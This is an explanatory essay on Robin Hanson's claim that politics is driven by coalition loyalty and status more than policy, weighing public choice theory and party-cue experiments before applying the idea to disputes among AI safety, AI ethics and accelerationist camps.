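# Robin Hanson's "politics isn't about policy" and debates over AI governance

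## What does "politics isn't about policy" claim, and why might it be true?

In 2008, the American economist Robin Hanson, a professor at George Mason University, argued that "politics isn't about policy." He holds that people take political positions mainly to raise the status of their own coalition (a group of people who support one another in contests for power, resources or respect) and to show loyalty to it, and only secondarily to get better policies. His reasoning draws on public choice, the branch of economics that treats voters and politicians as people who respond to incentives, and on signaling theory, which studies behavior that serves to show others a trait they cannot see directly. Writers on artificial intelligence have since applied the thesis to disputes over how governments should regulate AI.

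### The 2008 post

Hanson made the claim in *Politics isn't about Policy*, a post of a few hundred words on his blog, Overcoming Bias. He begins with fourteen slogans of the same form, among them that food isn't about nutrition and school isn't about learning. By his definition, saying that X is not about Y means that people commonly take Y to be the function behind most X behavior, while in fact "some other function Z drives X behavior more." Hanson is ranking two functions, so policy can come second and still matter a good deal. A voter who changes sides over a tax plan does not refute him, but evidence that the wish for good results is the stronger influence on most political behavior would.

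Hanson's example is the election of a high school class president. Students readily take part, though they have little idea what policies a class president could influence. They call these elections popularity contests, and Hanson agrees, because he thinks the vote settles which factions in the school rank higher. Athletes gain status if an athlete wins, and you gain status if your girlfriend's brother wins. Merely having a vote shows others that they should take you into account when they form coalitions.

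Hanson sees adult politics the same way. News coverage of elections focuses on the candidates' personalities, styles and friends. One explanation is that character is an easy way to guess which policies a candidate would adopt. Hanson thinks the reverse, that people care about policies mainly as clues to a candidate's character and affiliations. His only support for this is that it seems more obvious to him. The two explanations are hard to tell apart by observing voters, who would talk about character and policy together in either case.

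When no candidate is involved, Hanson thinks people judge a policy by whom it honors. In his examples, they want nationalized medicine so that poor sick people will feel cared for, military action so that foreigners will respect them, deregulation to show respect for hardworking business people, and official gay marriage to show that they accept gay people.

Hanson says this view explains three facts: voters tend to prefer proportional representation, many people refuse to vote when no candidate has earned their respect, and few take an interest in institutional reforms that would plausibly lead to better-informed policies. The post contains no data on any of these, and each has a rival explanation. A small party's supporters may want proportional representation to get the laws they favor. People who care about results would also take little interest in reforms they know they cannot bring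 about.

Many readers took the thesis as an accusation, and Hanson answered them in a later post, *'About' Isn't About You*. He complains that people typically respond by trying to prove they are the rare exception for whom politics really is about policy, and then show little interest in what the idea would mean for their world. He compares this to telling people that the sky is the roof of a cave held up by trees, and hearing them protest that they have always been great supporters of trees. He says he is describing how everyone breaks norms that everyone professes, and isn't trying to shame anybody into doing better. If loyalty and status motivate all sides of a dispute, pointing out those motives on one side gives no reason to prefer the other, and doesn't refute either side's arguments.

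### What one vote is worth

Public choice supplies a reason why the thesis might be true, and it fits in one line. For a person deciding whether and how to vote, let p be the chance that this single vote decides the election, B the value of getting the better policy, C the cost in time and trouble, and E the expressive benefit, meaning whatever the person gains from what the vote says about them or their group. The payoff from voting is then

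pB + E − C.

The instrumental motive for voting depends on B, the benefit to the voter if the preferred candidate wins, multiplied by p, the small chance that one vote decides the election. The voter gets E, the expressive benefit of voting, whether the candidate wins or loses.

Gelman, Silver and Edlin (2009), in *What is the probability your vote will make a difference?*, estimated p for the 2008 American presidential election, using state forecasts from the week before the vote. For each state, they multiplied the chance that it would be necessary for an electoral college victory by the chance that its vote would be tied if it was. The average American voter had about a 1 in 60 million chance of deciding the election. In New Mexico, Virginia, New Hampshire and Colorado, where the chance was highest, it was about 1 in 10 million.

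Suppose the better policy is worth $1,000 to the voter personally. With a 1 in 60 million chance of deciding the election, a vote for that policy has an expected practical value of about a six-hundredth of a cent. Any expressive benefit a person could notice, even a moment's satisfaction, is worth more. Bryan Caplan, an economist and a colleague of Hanson's at George Mason, makes the same point in his lecture notes *Expressive Voting*. If p is the probability that a person's choice decides the outcome, the person should give up a dollar of expressive value only for at least 1/p dollars of practical value. That is about a dollar for a diner, who gets chicken by ordering it, and $60 million for a voter at these odds.

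Aaron Edlin, Andrew Gelman and Noah Kaplan, two of whom also worked on the 2008 estimate, raise a serious objection to this arithmetic, which is that policies affect everybody. If the better policy is worth $1,000 to each of 330 million people, its total value is $330 billion, and a 1 in 60 million chance of bringing it about is worth $5,500. A voter who values a stranger's dollar at only one cent of their own still has $55 at stake, which is plenty to justify a trip to the polling station. The result also holds as the country grows, provided the race stays close, because p falls roughly in proportion to the number of voters while the number of people who benefit rises.

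The size of p is disputed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics and Rationality of Voting* (2016) contrasts the forecast-based estimates with binomial models, which treat voters as weighted coins and calculate how often they would split exactly evenly. Once either candidate has a lead, those models put the expected benefit of a vote at far less than a millionth of a penny. The forecast-based method is more believable because it allows for the polls being wrong about who is ahead. But its average covers states with very different chances. When Gelman (2016) repeated the exercise eight years later, he listed Maryland, Vermont, Idaho, Wyoming and Oklahoma among the states where a voter can forget about making any difference in the electoral college. He still recommended voting there, because the national margin affects how legitimate the winner seems. According to the Encyclopedia,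 political scientists who have looked for evidence of electoral mandates generally find that a winner's margin does not affect what the winner can get done.

So a small p is not enough to establish Hanson's thesis. It leaves a purely selfish voter with almost no instrumental reason to vote, but a mildly altruistic voter in a close state still has a good one. A sense of civic duty, which surveys find in most citizens, can also bring people to the polls, though it hardly helps them decide whom to vote for. The altruist and the loyalist would differ in how they choose. Someone who votes for the sake of 330 million people has a strong reason to find out which policy is better, because a mistaken vote does as much expected harm as a correct one does good.

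### Ignorance, expression and irrationality

Three theories in public choice start from the small p and part ways over what the voter does next.

In 1957, Anthony Downs focused on the time it takes to become informed. Learning about policy takes hours, and for the selfish voter above, even perfect knowledge of which side is better would be worth a six-hundredth of a cent. It is therefore sensible not to learn about politics, because one vote almost never changes the result. This is called rational ignorance. But Downs's voter cares only about B, and such a voter should not vote at all, so the theory doesn't explain why people do.

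Geoffrey Brennan and Loren Lomasky solved the puzzle with E. In their book *Democracy and Decision*, they compare voters to fans at a football game, who cheer to show which team they support, not because they think cheering will win the game. Caplan's lecture notes give an example of where this can lead. A country votes on whether to declare war on a hated enemy. Everyone who votes yes feels like a brave patriot, which is worth $100 to them, but a war would cost each citizen $100,000. If p is the chance of casting the deciding vote, a citizen votes yes whenever p times $100,000 is less than $100, which means whenever p is below 1 in 1,000. The chance is that low in any large electorate, so everyone votes for war and ends up $99,900 worse off.

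In *The Myth of the Rational Voter*, Caplan finds this story logically sound but psychologically odd. People who call for war generally believe it will be short and victorious, and few privately admit that it will ruin them. His alternative is rational irrationality, in which people hold comforting false beliefs about politics because doing so costs them almost nothing. If the wrong policy would cost a voter $10,000, the price of believing in it is only $10,000 multiplied by p, and people indulge in more irrationality when its price is low. In terms of the formula, Downs's voter has not looked up B, the expressive voter knows B and votes against it, and Caplan's voter has a false idea of B and prefers to keep it. An expressive protectionist supports tariffs out of patriotism despite thinking they make the country poorer, whereas a rationally irrational one is sure they make it richer.

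The theory implies that people should think more rationally when mistakes have serious consequences for them, and Caplan offers Stalin as a good example. Marxist philosophers objected to both modern genetics and modern physics. In biology, Stalin backed the quack Trofim Lysenko, and thousands of geneticists and plant biologists lost their posts. A similar purge was being prepared in physics when Lavrenty Beria, who ran the atomic project, asked its chief scientist whether relativity and quantum mechanics were contrary to materialism. The scientist replied that if they rejected those theories, they would have to reject the bomb too. The authorities abruptly canceled the conference that was to begin the purge.

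Laboratory evidence supports Caplan's view less well. Colin Camerer and Robin Hogarth reviewed 74 experiments that varied how much subjects earned for good performance, and most often the money made no difference to average performance. Caplan answers that experiments last a few hours, while people take months or years to get better at thinking about something, and that most experiments avoid religion and politics, where people have reasons to want the wrong answer. That defense is fair, but it leaves him relying on anecdotes and everyday observation. Tyler Cowen, another George Mason economist, asked in remarks that appear in Overcoming Bias' *Myth of the Rational Academic* why voters aren't even more irrational if their political errors do them no harm. Many people believe in astrology, for example, yet few demand that their leaders consult it. Cowen thinks that political irrationality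 is selective and serves to make people feel good about themselves, so a theory of it has to explain which false beliefs people choose.

Caplan recalled on Econlib (2009) that when Hanson arrived at George Mason ten years earlier, he was a hard-line rational choice theorist who insisted on "a story without fools" for every political phenomenon. By Caplan's account, Hanson reversed himself almost completely after the two spent a couple of years arguing about irrational voters, a change Caplan describes as a conversion. But Caplan's own notes record that Hanson, along with Cowen, still rejects the standard argument for expressive voting. They point out that nobody feels like a great person after giving a penny to charity, so there is little reason to feel like one after casting a vote that almost certainly won't matter. Perhaps the expressive benefit of a vote shrinks along with its chance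 of changing the outcome. Caplan replies by appealing to introspection, which is unlikely to persuade readers whose own introspection differs from his.

### Loyalty and how to show it

The objection is much weaker if E depends on other people. A warm feeling about having done good may well depend on whether one did any, but the approval of friends and allies depends on what they conclude about a person, regardless of p. Caplan touches on this when he discusses beliefs about history. Someone alone on a desert island can safely hold any view of the past. Once a second person arrives, someone with an odd view can lose respect because the view is different, even if it is right. Where everyone else believes something bizarre, the person who scoffs at it is the one who loses respect. A possible answer to Cowen's question about which false beliefs people choose is that they choose the ones their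 coalition rewards.

A coalition has a practical reason to care about loyalty. It shares protection and favors among its members, so it attracts people who want these benefits but will leave when trouble comes. It can't observe loyalty directly, and disloyal people can promise it as easily as loyal ones. Suppose membership is worth 10 to anyone who gets it. If showing support is a burden of only 1 for everyone, both sincere people and opportunists will do it, and the coalition can't tell them apart. A useful signal has to be a burden of more than 10 for opportunists and less than 10 for sincere members. A march in the rain partly works this way, because believers get some enjoyment from it while pretenders just lose a Saturday.

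Beliefs can also show loyalty to a group, as the evolutionary psychologist John Tooby argued in Edge's *Coalitional Instincts*. In his account, ancestors without a coalition were at the mercy of everyone else, so the urge to belong is older than any policy reason for belonging and doesn't depend on one. To earn a place in a group, a person must show support for it over its rivals. Exaggerated or bizarre claims show this support much better than plain truths, because nonmembers would have no factual reason to make them. Any honest person might state a plain truth, so it is nearly useless as a signal.

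A remark is evidence of loyalty only if loyal members are more likely than other people to make it. Suppose 90 percent of a party's loyal members would say that the town bridge needs repair, and so would 90 percent of everybody else. A listener who hears this learns nothing about the speaker's loyalty. Now suppose 30 percent of loyal members would say that the party's leader has never made a mistake, but only 1 percent of other people would. Hearing this raises the odds that the speaker is loyal thirtyfold. The remark also makes the speaker somewhat less credible to outsiders, which matters little to someone who intends to stay in the party but a good deal to someone who wants the option of leaving.

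Tooby adds that an issue on which everyone agrees is no longer useful against rivals, because it does not make them look bad. He notes that many people think there are more slaves now than in the nineteenth century, yet few of his contemporaries are active abolitionists. His essay is a short argument without experiments, and it should at least be amended to say that a plain truth can become an excellent sign of loyalty once the other side has committed itself to denying it. We therefore cannot infer that a belief is false just because it marks membership in a coalition.

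Hanson and the writer Kevin Simler combined these ideas in their book *The Elephant in the Brain* (2018), which contrasts a citizen with an apparatchik. The citizen wants good outcomes for the country, and so would care whether their vote could be decisive, study the issues before voting and change their mind without much pain. The apparatchik is a functionary in a one-party state whose career and safety depend on seeming loyal, and who therefore has every reason to profess the approved opinions with feeling and no reason to check them. Simler and Hanson think actual voters are more like the apparatchik, because they turn out regardless of the odds that their vote will be decisive, know little and hold their opinions fiercely. Both figures can be sincere. The book argues that people hide such motives from themselves, since someone who sincerely believes in their own high purposes is better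 at convincing others of them. Hanson has since applied this idea to factions in another Overcoming Bias post. He argues that norms of neutrality forbid openly favoring one's own side, so each faction presents itself as merely holding a different opinion about what is good for everyone.

Hanson's thesis is about what drives political behavior, and people who mostly want to look good could in principle still produce decent laws. The Daily Economy's *How Self-Interest Civilizes Politics* borrows the social theorist Jon Elster's idea of the civilizing force of hypocrisy. People who argue in public have to give reasons that sound impartial, and opponents can then hold them to those reasons. A politician who opposes a tax in the name of the poor, purely for show, will find it awkward to vote next month for something that hurts the poor.

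### Three predictions

The weakness of any account that relies on E is that E can be used to explain any choice. If a voter backs a policy that helps them, the motive can be called instrumental, and if the policy hurts them, it can be called expressive. Hamlin and Jennings (2011), in *Expressive Political Behaviour*, acknowledge the common complaint that the idea is ad hoc and predicts little. They respond by defining an expressive benefit more narrowly, as one that comes from the meaning of an act rather than from its consequences or the plain pleasure of doing it. They think purely expressive and purely instrumental choices are rare, and that expression should dominate where it sacrifices little in results. Hanson's thesis is open to the same complaint, and it is useful only if it makes predictions that could prove false. Three such predictions follow from the reasoning above.

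If people support a policy to stand with their side rather than for what it would do, their opinion of it should change when a different party or leader proposes it, even if its content stays the same. A fair test has to describe the policy fully, because people who know little about a bill can reasonably treat its sponsor as a clue to what it contains.

If Hanson is right, people should also seek little information about the results of policies. On its own, this is weak evidence for his claim, because Downs predicts the same of voters who care only about results. Rationally ignorant voters and loyal ones should behave differently when information is easy to get or when they are already paying attention. The rationally ignorant would glance at evidence on whether a program worked, while the loyal would skip it for news of who is winning and who has disgraced themselves.

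Finally, if politics isn't about policy, a policy that makes the right statement but works badly should be more popular than one that works well but makes the wrong statement or none. Caplan's notes give environmental policy as an example. He thinks voters are strangely hostile to cheap remedies such as emissions trading or adding lime to acidified lakes. Here too, we have to rule out the possibility that people prefer the symbolic policy because they honestly believe it works. Stronger evidence would come from people who keep supporting the policy after learning that it doesn't work.

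## Does evidence from ordinary politics support the claim?

People often judge a policy by who backs it, even when they can read what it contains. How far this supports Hanson depends on whether we test the strong version of his thesis, that policy hardly matters to people, or the weak version, that the coalition behind a policy matters more than people admit. Hanson's own definition falls between the two, since he ranks loyalty and status above policy but leaves policy some influence.

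Two economists who blogged about the thesis, Caplan and Hanson himself, ended up nearer the weak version. In 2008, Caplan's only assessment on Econlib was "I think he exaggerates," followed by a Howard Stern clip that he thought supported Hanson. The next year, he quoted on Econlib a passage in which Hanson made the weaker claim that politics "isn't mainly about policy." Hanson added that politicians mostly want credit for appearing to do what voters like, which assumes that voters prefer some policies to others.

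David Henderson, Caplan's co-blogger, wrote on Econlib (2017) that he first rejected the aphorism because he easily found counterexamples. But after some years of watching political debates with Hanson in mind, he found that it almost always made them clearer. He thought it explained why Republicans and Democrats each oppose a policy from the other party and then support a similar one from their own, and why most of the antiwar movement went quiet when President Obama continued some wars and started others. He now says that politics is "usually" not about policy. Counterexamples refute only the claim that politics is never about policy, so Henderson was right to stop relying on them. But his own cases are also weak evidence, because he picked them and they have other explanations. For example, he thinks College Republicans invited the provocateur Milo Yiannopoulos to campus to taunt the left,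 with no policy in mind, but one of his readers replied that the policy could be free speech. An experiment can provide better evidence by changing a policy's sponsor while keeping the policy the same.

### Welfare plans with party labels

In *Party Over Policy* (2003), the psychologist Geoffrey Cohen asked 48 liberal and 31 conservative college students, all with firm views on welfare, to judge a state welfare plan that he had written up as a newspaper report. The generous plan paid almost $800 a month to a family with one child and added food stamps, housing and day care subsidies, and college tuition. The harsh plan paid $250 and cut families off for life after eighteen months. No real program fell outside this range. Each student read one plan and learned either that 95 percent of House Democrats and 10 percent of Republicans supported it, or the reverse. Information about which party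 or leader backs a policy is called a party cue.

The students then rated the plan from 1 (extremely opposed) to 7 (extremely in favor). Their average ratings were:

| Plan and backers | Liberal students | Conservative students |
|---|---|---|
| Generous, Democrats in favor | 5.22 | 2.38 |
| Harsh, Democrats in favor | 5.70 | 3.00 |
| Generous, Republicans in favor | 3.75 | 6.13 |
| Harsh, Republicans in favor | 2.55 | 4.86 |

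In Cohen's study, liberals and conservatives both supported whichever welfare plan their own party supported. Conservatives liked a generous Republican plan about twice as much as a strict Democratic one, and the plan's content had no direct effect on either group's support.

The table contains some evidence against the strong version of the claim, which otherwise seems to follow. When the other party backed the plan, students still preferred the version that suited their own ideology. Liberals, for example, disliked a Republican plan less if it was generous. When their own party backed the plan, students preferred the version that went against their ideology, and the two effects cancel out in the averages. Cohen suggests that people may trust a party more when it argues against its usual bias, which would be a sensible way to use an endorsement as evidence about a policy. Each cell had few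 students, though, so the smaller differences are uncertain.

Cohen's later experiments ruled out several innocent explanations. Without any party cue, liberals rated the generous plan 4.75 and the harsh one 3.31, so they could tell the plans apart. Other liberals rated the harsh plan 5.00 when told that Democrats backed it, and the generous plan 3.20 when told that Republicans backed it. Students who knew more about welfare followed their party just as much as those who knew less. Conservatives who saw both plans side by side also reversed their preferences. They reported reading the article as closely as students who got no party cue, and they remembered about as many details (9.8 against 10.1), so they weren't just skimming for the party's name.

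When Cohen asked the students what had shaped their opinions, they mostly credited the plan's details and their own philosophy of government. They gave much less credit to what the typical Democrat or Republican believes, though they expected other people, especially their opponents, to follow their party. This is very good evidence for the weak version. Cohen's final experiment suggests how people can be so wrong about themselves. The party's position changed what students assumed about the plan's factual qualities and moral meaning. In his example, a Republican whose party supports a job training program will think of it as teaching important skills rather than giving money away.

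It is harder to show that the students were signaling. Cohen had 29 liberals answer anonymously by sealing unsigned questionnaires in envelopes and putting them in a drop-box. Learning that Democrats opposed the generous plan still lowered its rating from 5.20 to 4.07. In *The invisible hand of partisan irrationality*, the philosopher Jimmy Licon (2024) responds to a similar objection about the secret ballot. He replies that many people advertise their politics with clothing, bumper stickers and lawn signs, which encourages others to do the same. This explains public displays better than it explains anonymous answers. Hanson's theory of self-deception offers a better explanation, because people who sincerely adopt their coalition's opinions would keep them in private, but if he relies on it, private behavior can no longer count as evidence against his claim.

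### What a president's endorsement is worth

Cohen invented his plans, but Barber and Pope (2018), in *Does Party Trump Ideology?*, used real statements by Donald Trump, who had taken both conservative and liberal positions. This let them separate loyalty to a party from loyalty to an ideology, which are hard to tell apart in the United States because most conservatives are Republicans. The people most likely to follow Trump in either direction were strong Republicans, those who approved of him, those who called themselves conservatives and those who knew little about politics. Barber and Pope conclude that group loyalty motivates opinion more than ideological principles do. This comes close to Hanson's ranking, but someone can lack a consistent ideology and still care whether a policy works. People who know little about politics may also follow a leader to fill in what they don't know, rather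 than out of loyalty.

In October 2025, the polling firm Public First tried to measure political loyalty in dollars for the news outlet POLITICO, which published the results in November. It showed 2,051 American adults pairs of imaginary bills, listing only each bill's measurable effects, such as changes in taxes, jobs or grocery prices, and who supported or opposed it. According to Newsmax (2025), the typical Trump voter would accept about $65 a month ($780 a year) in extra taxes for a bill that Trump backed, but only $27 a month if Republican lawmakers backed it without him. People who had voted for Kamala Harris would pay $61 a month for a bill that Democrats backed, and would support one that Trump backed only if it cut their taxes by at least $33 a month. They would also forgo more than 1,000 new jobs in their state, or 40 cents off the price of eggs, according to Daily Caller News Foundation's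 *Trump supporters willing to take tax hit for MAGA-endorsed policy, poll finds* (2025).

The two amounts, $65 and $61, are nearly the same, although Newsmax presents the result as Republicans being willing to pay almost twice as much as Democrats. These figures suggest that loyalty to one's own side is about equally strong in both parties.

The strong version of the claim, that policy hardly matters, is hard to defend here because it implies that no realistic tax increase would put off a loyal voter. Raw Story's *Trump voters reach ‘breaking point’ as prices continue to soar* reports that POLITICO's Jessica Piper made this point when she wrote that Trump's supporters "also have a breaking point." She also thought that Democratic victories that week suggested his agenda had pushed voters too far, but this inference is weaker because election results also depend on who turns out.

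The dollar figures are somewhat suspect. Nobody had to pay the $65, and a survey answer, like a vote, lets people express loyalty with little consequence for themselves. Public First also deliberately left out what the bills would do, so respondents had to guess what the taxes would pay for. A Trump voter who thinks Trump's policies are usually good could accept the tax in return for benefits that the pollsters hadn't mentioned.

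Opinion moved less on a real bill. In June 2025, the polling firm Cygnal (2025) asked about the package of policies in Trump's One Big Beautiful Bill, both with and without his name. Adding his name lowered support from 49 to 45 percent and raised opposition from 43 to 48 percent, enough to turn a lead into a deficit. Larger shifts may have partly canceled out if Trump's name attracted some people and repelled others, and some respondents probably recognized the bill even without his name.

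The US Environmental Protection Agency endorsed spraying citrus crops with antibiotics under both Trump and Biden. Burnitt, Gars and Stalinski (2025) could therefore truthfully credit the decision to either administration while giving the same scientific arguments. In their field experiment with 5,566 people, participants supported spraying less when the decision was credited to the other party's administration. The researchers are interested in whether partisan oversight erodes trust in regulators, and trust may fully explain the result. Few people can check the science of antibiotics on citrus trees, so they have to decide whether to believe the agency.

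### Following a party to save time

A busy voter who cares only about good policy may still have good reason to follow a party. Suppose her party endorses 80 percent of the bills she would favor after careful study and 20 percent of those she would oppose. She skims a bill and thinks there is a 40 percent chance that she would favor it if she studied it properly. Learning that her party has endorsed it multiplies the odds by four, which raises that chance to about 73 percent. She should now support a bill she was inclined to reject, even if she feels no loyalty to the party.

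Hanson dismisses this kind of explanation in his post with hardly any argument, but the explanation fits much of the evidence above. Voters who use their party's position as a shortcut should rely on it less once they have good information about the policy itself, while voters who follow the party out of loyalty have no reason to rely on it less.

The psychologist Ryan McKay and a colleague at Royal Holloway, University of London, tested a similar idea. NOMIS Foundation's *Policy over party* (2026) reports that people who received clear policy information were less likely to base their opinions on party cues. Encouraging people to think harder about politics made no measurable difference. The shortcut explanation predicts this, since thinking harder is little help to someone who lacks the facts.

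Cohen's students had the facts and followed their party anyway. One likely reason for the difference is that he selected strong partisans. In any round of recruitment, only 4 to 17 percent of students qualified as conservatives by his criteria, so his results may not describe the average voter. People can also use their party's position as a shortcut even when they have a full description of a plan, because knowing that a family will get $250 a month isn't enough to know how the plan will affect poverty or employment. But that doesn't explain well why liberals preferred the harsh plan once Democrats backed it, and some of them were probably just siding with their party.

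Other research counts more directly against the strong version. Ben Tappin, Adam Berinsky and David Rand (2023) found that arguments still persuaded people whose party leader took the other side. People who cared only about standing with their leader would have ignored the arguments. Anthony Fowler (2020), and Lilla Orr and Gregory Huber (2020), found that policy disagreement explains much of what looks like party loyalty. A voter who always chooses Republicans may agree with them more often than with Democrats, so her voting record is weak evidence of her motives.

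John Bullock and colleagues (2015) offered people small payments for correct answers to factual questions about politics, and the gap between Democrats' and Republicans' answers shrank. Some people had evidently been giving the answer that favored their party while suspecting it was wrong. This casts doubt on reading survey answers as sincere beliefs, including in the experiments that seem to support Hanson. But it also shows that people favor their own side when they gain nothing from being accurate, as is usually the case for voters.

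Policy disagreements may come from coalitions. David Pinsof (2018), in *Evolutionary Origins of Political Ideology*, used a long-running survey of American voters to test whether people's policy views are better explained by their general belief in equality or by their feelings about the groups involved. Feelings about groups were the better explanation for every policy he examined. They would also explain why Democrats favor teachers' unions but not police unions, while Republicans do the reverse, a pattern Licon attributes to signaling. Pinsof's results support the weak version of the claim, since most people would rather cite a principle than an alliance. They don't support the strong version, because people who want their allies to win have good reason to care which policies pass.

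### Politicians who signal to voters

In a working paper from February 2026, the economists Daron Acemoglu, Georgy Egorov and Konstantin Sonin offer a formal rival to Hanson's account. They ask why cultural issues such as immigration and nationalism have become so central to politics if voters care mainly about the economy. As BFI's *Multidimensional Signaling and the Rise of Cultural Politics* (2026) explains, each party in their model has two types of candidate. "Normal" candidates have views fairly close to the median voter's, while "elite-captured" candidates are further away on both economics and culture. Voters want to avoid elite-captured candidates, but economic policy is complicated, so they can't see clearly what a candidate would do. Cultural positions are much easier to understand.

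Suppose half of all candidates are captured, and nearly everyone promises higher wages, so voters learn almost nothing from the promise. Suppose also that 60 percent of normal candidates take a hard line on immigration, but only 20 percent of captured ones do, because they find it distasteful. A candidate who takes the hard line then has a 75 percent chance of being normal, so even voters who care only about their wages should pay close attention to what candidates say about immigration. Candidates know this, which gives them a reason to exaggerate their cultural views. The parties can end up with similar economic policies but sharply different cultural rhetoric, and that rhetoric can win elections even as it moves away from what the median voter wants.

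Both accounts explain why campaigns are full of symbolic gestures. In Hanson's, ordinary people use them to signal loyalty to their own coalition, whereas in the model, politicians use them to signal to voters, who treat them as clues to economic policy. The model is a mathematical version of the idea that Hanson reversed in his 2008 post.

The accounts also differ on what better journalism would achieve. If Acemoglu and his co-authors are right, clearer economic reporting should make cultural politics less attractive, because voters would no longer need the clues. If Hanson is right, most people would ignore the reporting. McKay's results slightly favor the model on this point, though they concern opinions about policies rather than choices between candidates. The model is theoretical, with no data of its own, and it assumes that voters care most about economics. It also does little to explain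 the responses of Cohen's students, who had no candidate to choose and could read the benefit levels themselves.

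## How has the claim been used to read disputes among AI experts and advocates?

People who work on AI policy know far more about it than most voters know about welfare, so they have less need to use a party's position as a shortcut. If loyalty and status still shape their disputes, ignorance is a poor explanation for it. Hanson takes part in these disputes, and he has publicly explained why he once advised the government to do less than he favors.

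### "Do nothing"

In 2025, the White House asked for public input on how to sustain and enhance America's dominance in AI. Hanson answered, "Do nothing." He wanted the government to allow a global free market in AI and leave any harms to ordinary law and liability, because he thought AI had not shown special risks that deserved special treatment. He then told his blog readers that he has AI proposals he thinks would improve on doing nothing, including insurance against robots taking people's jobs and special liability for "foom," slang for an AI that rapidly improves itself beyond human control.

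Hanson left these out because of how he thinks policy gets made. He divides society into masses, experts and elites. In a democracy the masses get the policies they want, and elites such as lobbyists, agency staff, think tank advisers and journalists decide the rest, except when they defer to experts. The masses know little about AI, so he thinks the only message that can reach them is a yes or no to the question "Is there a problem here?" If they hear no, little will happen. If they hear yes, elites will fight over what to do, with little experience of AI problems and no experts who have solved them, and Hanson expects the resulting policies to be worse than nothing. He therefore answered no and didn't mention insurance or liability, because he expected any mention of them to come across as a yes.

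Hanson supports this by arguing that governments do well with water, electricity, roads and mail, where ordinary people have long experience and can see what they are getting. He says they do badly with nuclear energy, zoning, education and medicine, where the value is harder to see and elites grab money and power. He gives no data for either list, and anyone who thinks drug regulation or public schooling has done more good than harm will reject part of the second. His argument also gets weaker as the public gains experience of AI.

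One of Hanson's readers objected that bad regulation might be better than none if the danger is extinction, since it could buy time. Others doubted that time would help, or pointed out that rules may slow careful developers more than reckless ones. High stakes don't settle this, because in a world of 8 billion people, changing the chance of extinction by a tenth of a percentage point means 8 million expected deaths, whether regulation prevents them or causes them. The objection therefore needs some reason to think that poor regulation would usually lower the risk. A better reply in the same discussion was that a few rules, such as protection for whistleblowers, look good on almost any assumptions. Hanson has made two such proposals himself, so he could agree and still fear what else would come with them.

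Hanson's answer is harder to reconcile with his own call for candor. In 2008, he wrote that readers should be more skeptical of a writer who probably filters his words to gain the support of his own side. Hanson filtered his own words in his submission to the White House, though his stated purpose was better policy. He said so openly on his blog, but an official who read only the submission would not have learned that he favors special policies for AI.

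The episode also fits awkwardly with his thesis, because someone who slants his advice to get a better result is acting on an instrumental motive, which Hanson thinks is secondary in politics. But a free-market economist takes little social risk in telling the government to leave a market alone, so he may have had a social motive too. The advice was at least consistent with his earlier views. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson* (2019), he said it was the wrong time to put much effort into AI risk, partly because people would understand the problem better later.

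### Humans against AIs

Hanson has a coalition explanation for why people fear AI, in which the coalition is humanity as a whole. In his 2023 essay *What are reasonable AI fears*, he asked why people are so willing to "other" AIs, meaning to treat them as outsiders. He blamed prejudice against the idea of a metal mind, and fear of change made worse by ignorance of what future AIs will be like. He has also said that his best single explanation for why opinions about AI risk vary so much is that some people "other" AIs more than others do.

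In *AI Risk Convo Synthesis*, Hanson cites as evidence an exercise in which Ezra Karger and Philip Tetlock had AI experts discuss the danger with superforecasters, people with strong records of predicting events. Karger and Tetlock ran similar discussions about nuclear war, biological attacks and climate change, and Hanson points out that only on AI did long discussion fail to narrow the gap. A reader offered a simpler explanation, that the other three dangers have a scientific or historical record that can force people to change their minds, and AI has much less of one. Sincere people without shared evidence would also keep disagreeing.

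*Does AI risk “other” the AIs?* reconstructs Hanson's argument in three steps. First, people fear future AIs more than future humans because they expect AIs to be more likely to murder everyone or to have values that would make the future worthless. Second, neither expectation is true. Third, the extra fear is therefore best understood as arbitrary partiality toward one's own group. The argument depends on the second step, a claim about AI that insight into human loyalty can't establish. If the expectations are reasonable, we don't need partiality to explain the fear.

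### Camps and tribes

Other writers have applied the idea to rivalry among AI experts and advocates. The AI safety camp worries mainly about catastrophic harm from advanced AI, while the AI ethics camp worries mainly about harm AI systems already cause, such as discrimination. Accelerationists want companies to develop AI faster, with few rules specific to AI.

The safety and ethics camps clashed in March 2023, when the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit focused on extreme risks, published an open letter asking AI labs to pause training their most powerful systems for at least six months. More than 30,000 people signed it. Critics from the ethics camp objected that the letter put speculative dangers ahead of harm the industry was already causing.

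*Views on AI aren't binary — they're plural* (Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, 2024) collects what the camps say about each other, much of it about character. Ethics researchers accuse the safety camp of being a narrow group of affluent, highly educated white men who worry about extinction because lesser AI harms are unlikely to reach them. Safety researchers complain that their critics call worry about extinction a fetish or a religion without answering the arguments for it. Some have dismissed the ethics camp's complaints as merely arguments about status.

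Bristow and colleagues find that the AI safety and AI ethics camps both distrust technology companies and support many of the same policies. People who cared only about results might be expected to join forces, so the split seems to fit Hanson's claim. But the camps also differ in their forecasts and values. The safety camp generally thinks that people will eventually be able to build autonomous agents that nobody can control, while the ethics camp thinks the chance of this in the foreseeable future is negligible. Anyone who thinks the chance is negligible will regard money spent on preventing rogue AI as wasted, and may well doubt the good faith of those who ask for it. Safety researchers also tend to think about the greatest number of people, including future generations, while ethics researchers give priority to those who are worst off now.

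Michel Justen's *A guide to the AI tribes* (2026) takes the tribal comparison further, defining a tribe as a group whose members share core beliefs about AI, feel camaraderie, and have common events, funding or forums. Tribes develop their own status ladders and sort people into insiders and outsiders. By this definition, people who see AI as a "normal technology," as transformative as electricity but no more alien, are not a tribe, because nobody holds conferences or lobbies for that view.

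Justen leaves out China hawks for a different reason. Nearly everyone in Washington wants to beat China, and people use that goal to argue both for denying China advanced chips and for selling them freely. He advises asking which policy a speaker is using the slogan to promote. This nearly reverses Hanson's thesis, because the speaker is using a show of loyalty as cover for pursuing a policy.

Justen's history also includes a change of mind that loyalty explains poorly. Around 1998, Eliezer Yudkowsky, now a leading advocate of stopping AI development, declared that the interim meaning of life was to reach the singularity (the point at which machines surpass human intelligence) as fast as possible. His companions on an internet mailing list were techno-optimists. By 2001 he was trying to work out how to make AI benevolent, and he grew more worried when he couldn't. Hardly any safety camp existed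 then to reward him for changing his mind.

Status and money could explain more about people who joined later. Open Philanthropy, a foundation now called Coefficient Giving, has put more than $530 million into reducing AI risks since 2016. Justen discloses that it also funds the journalism center where he works.

### Does talk of extinction distract from present harms?

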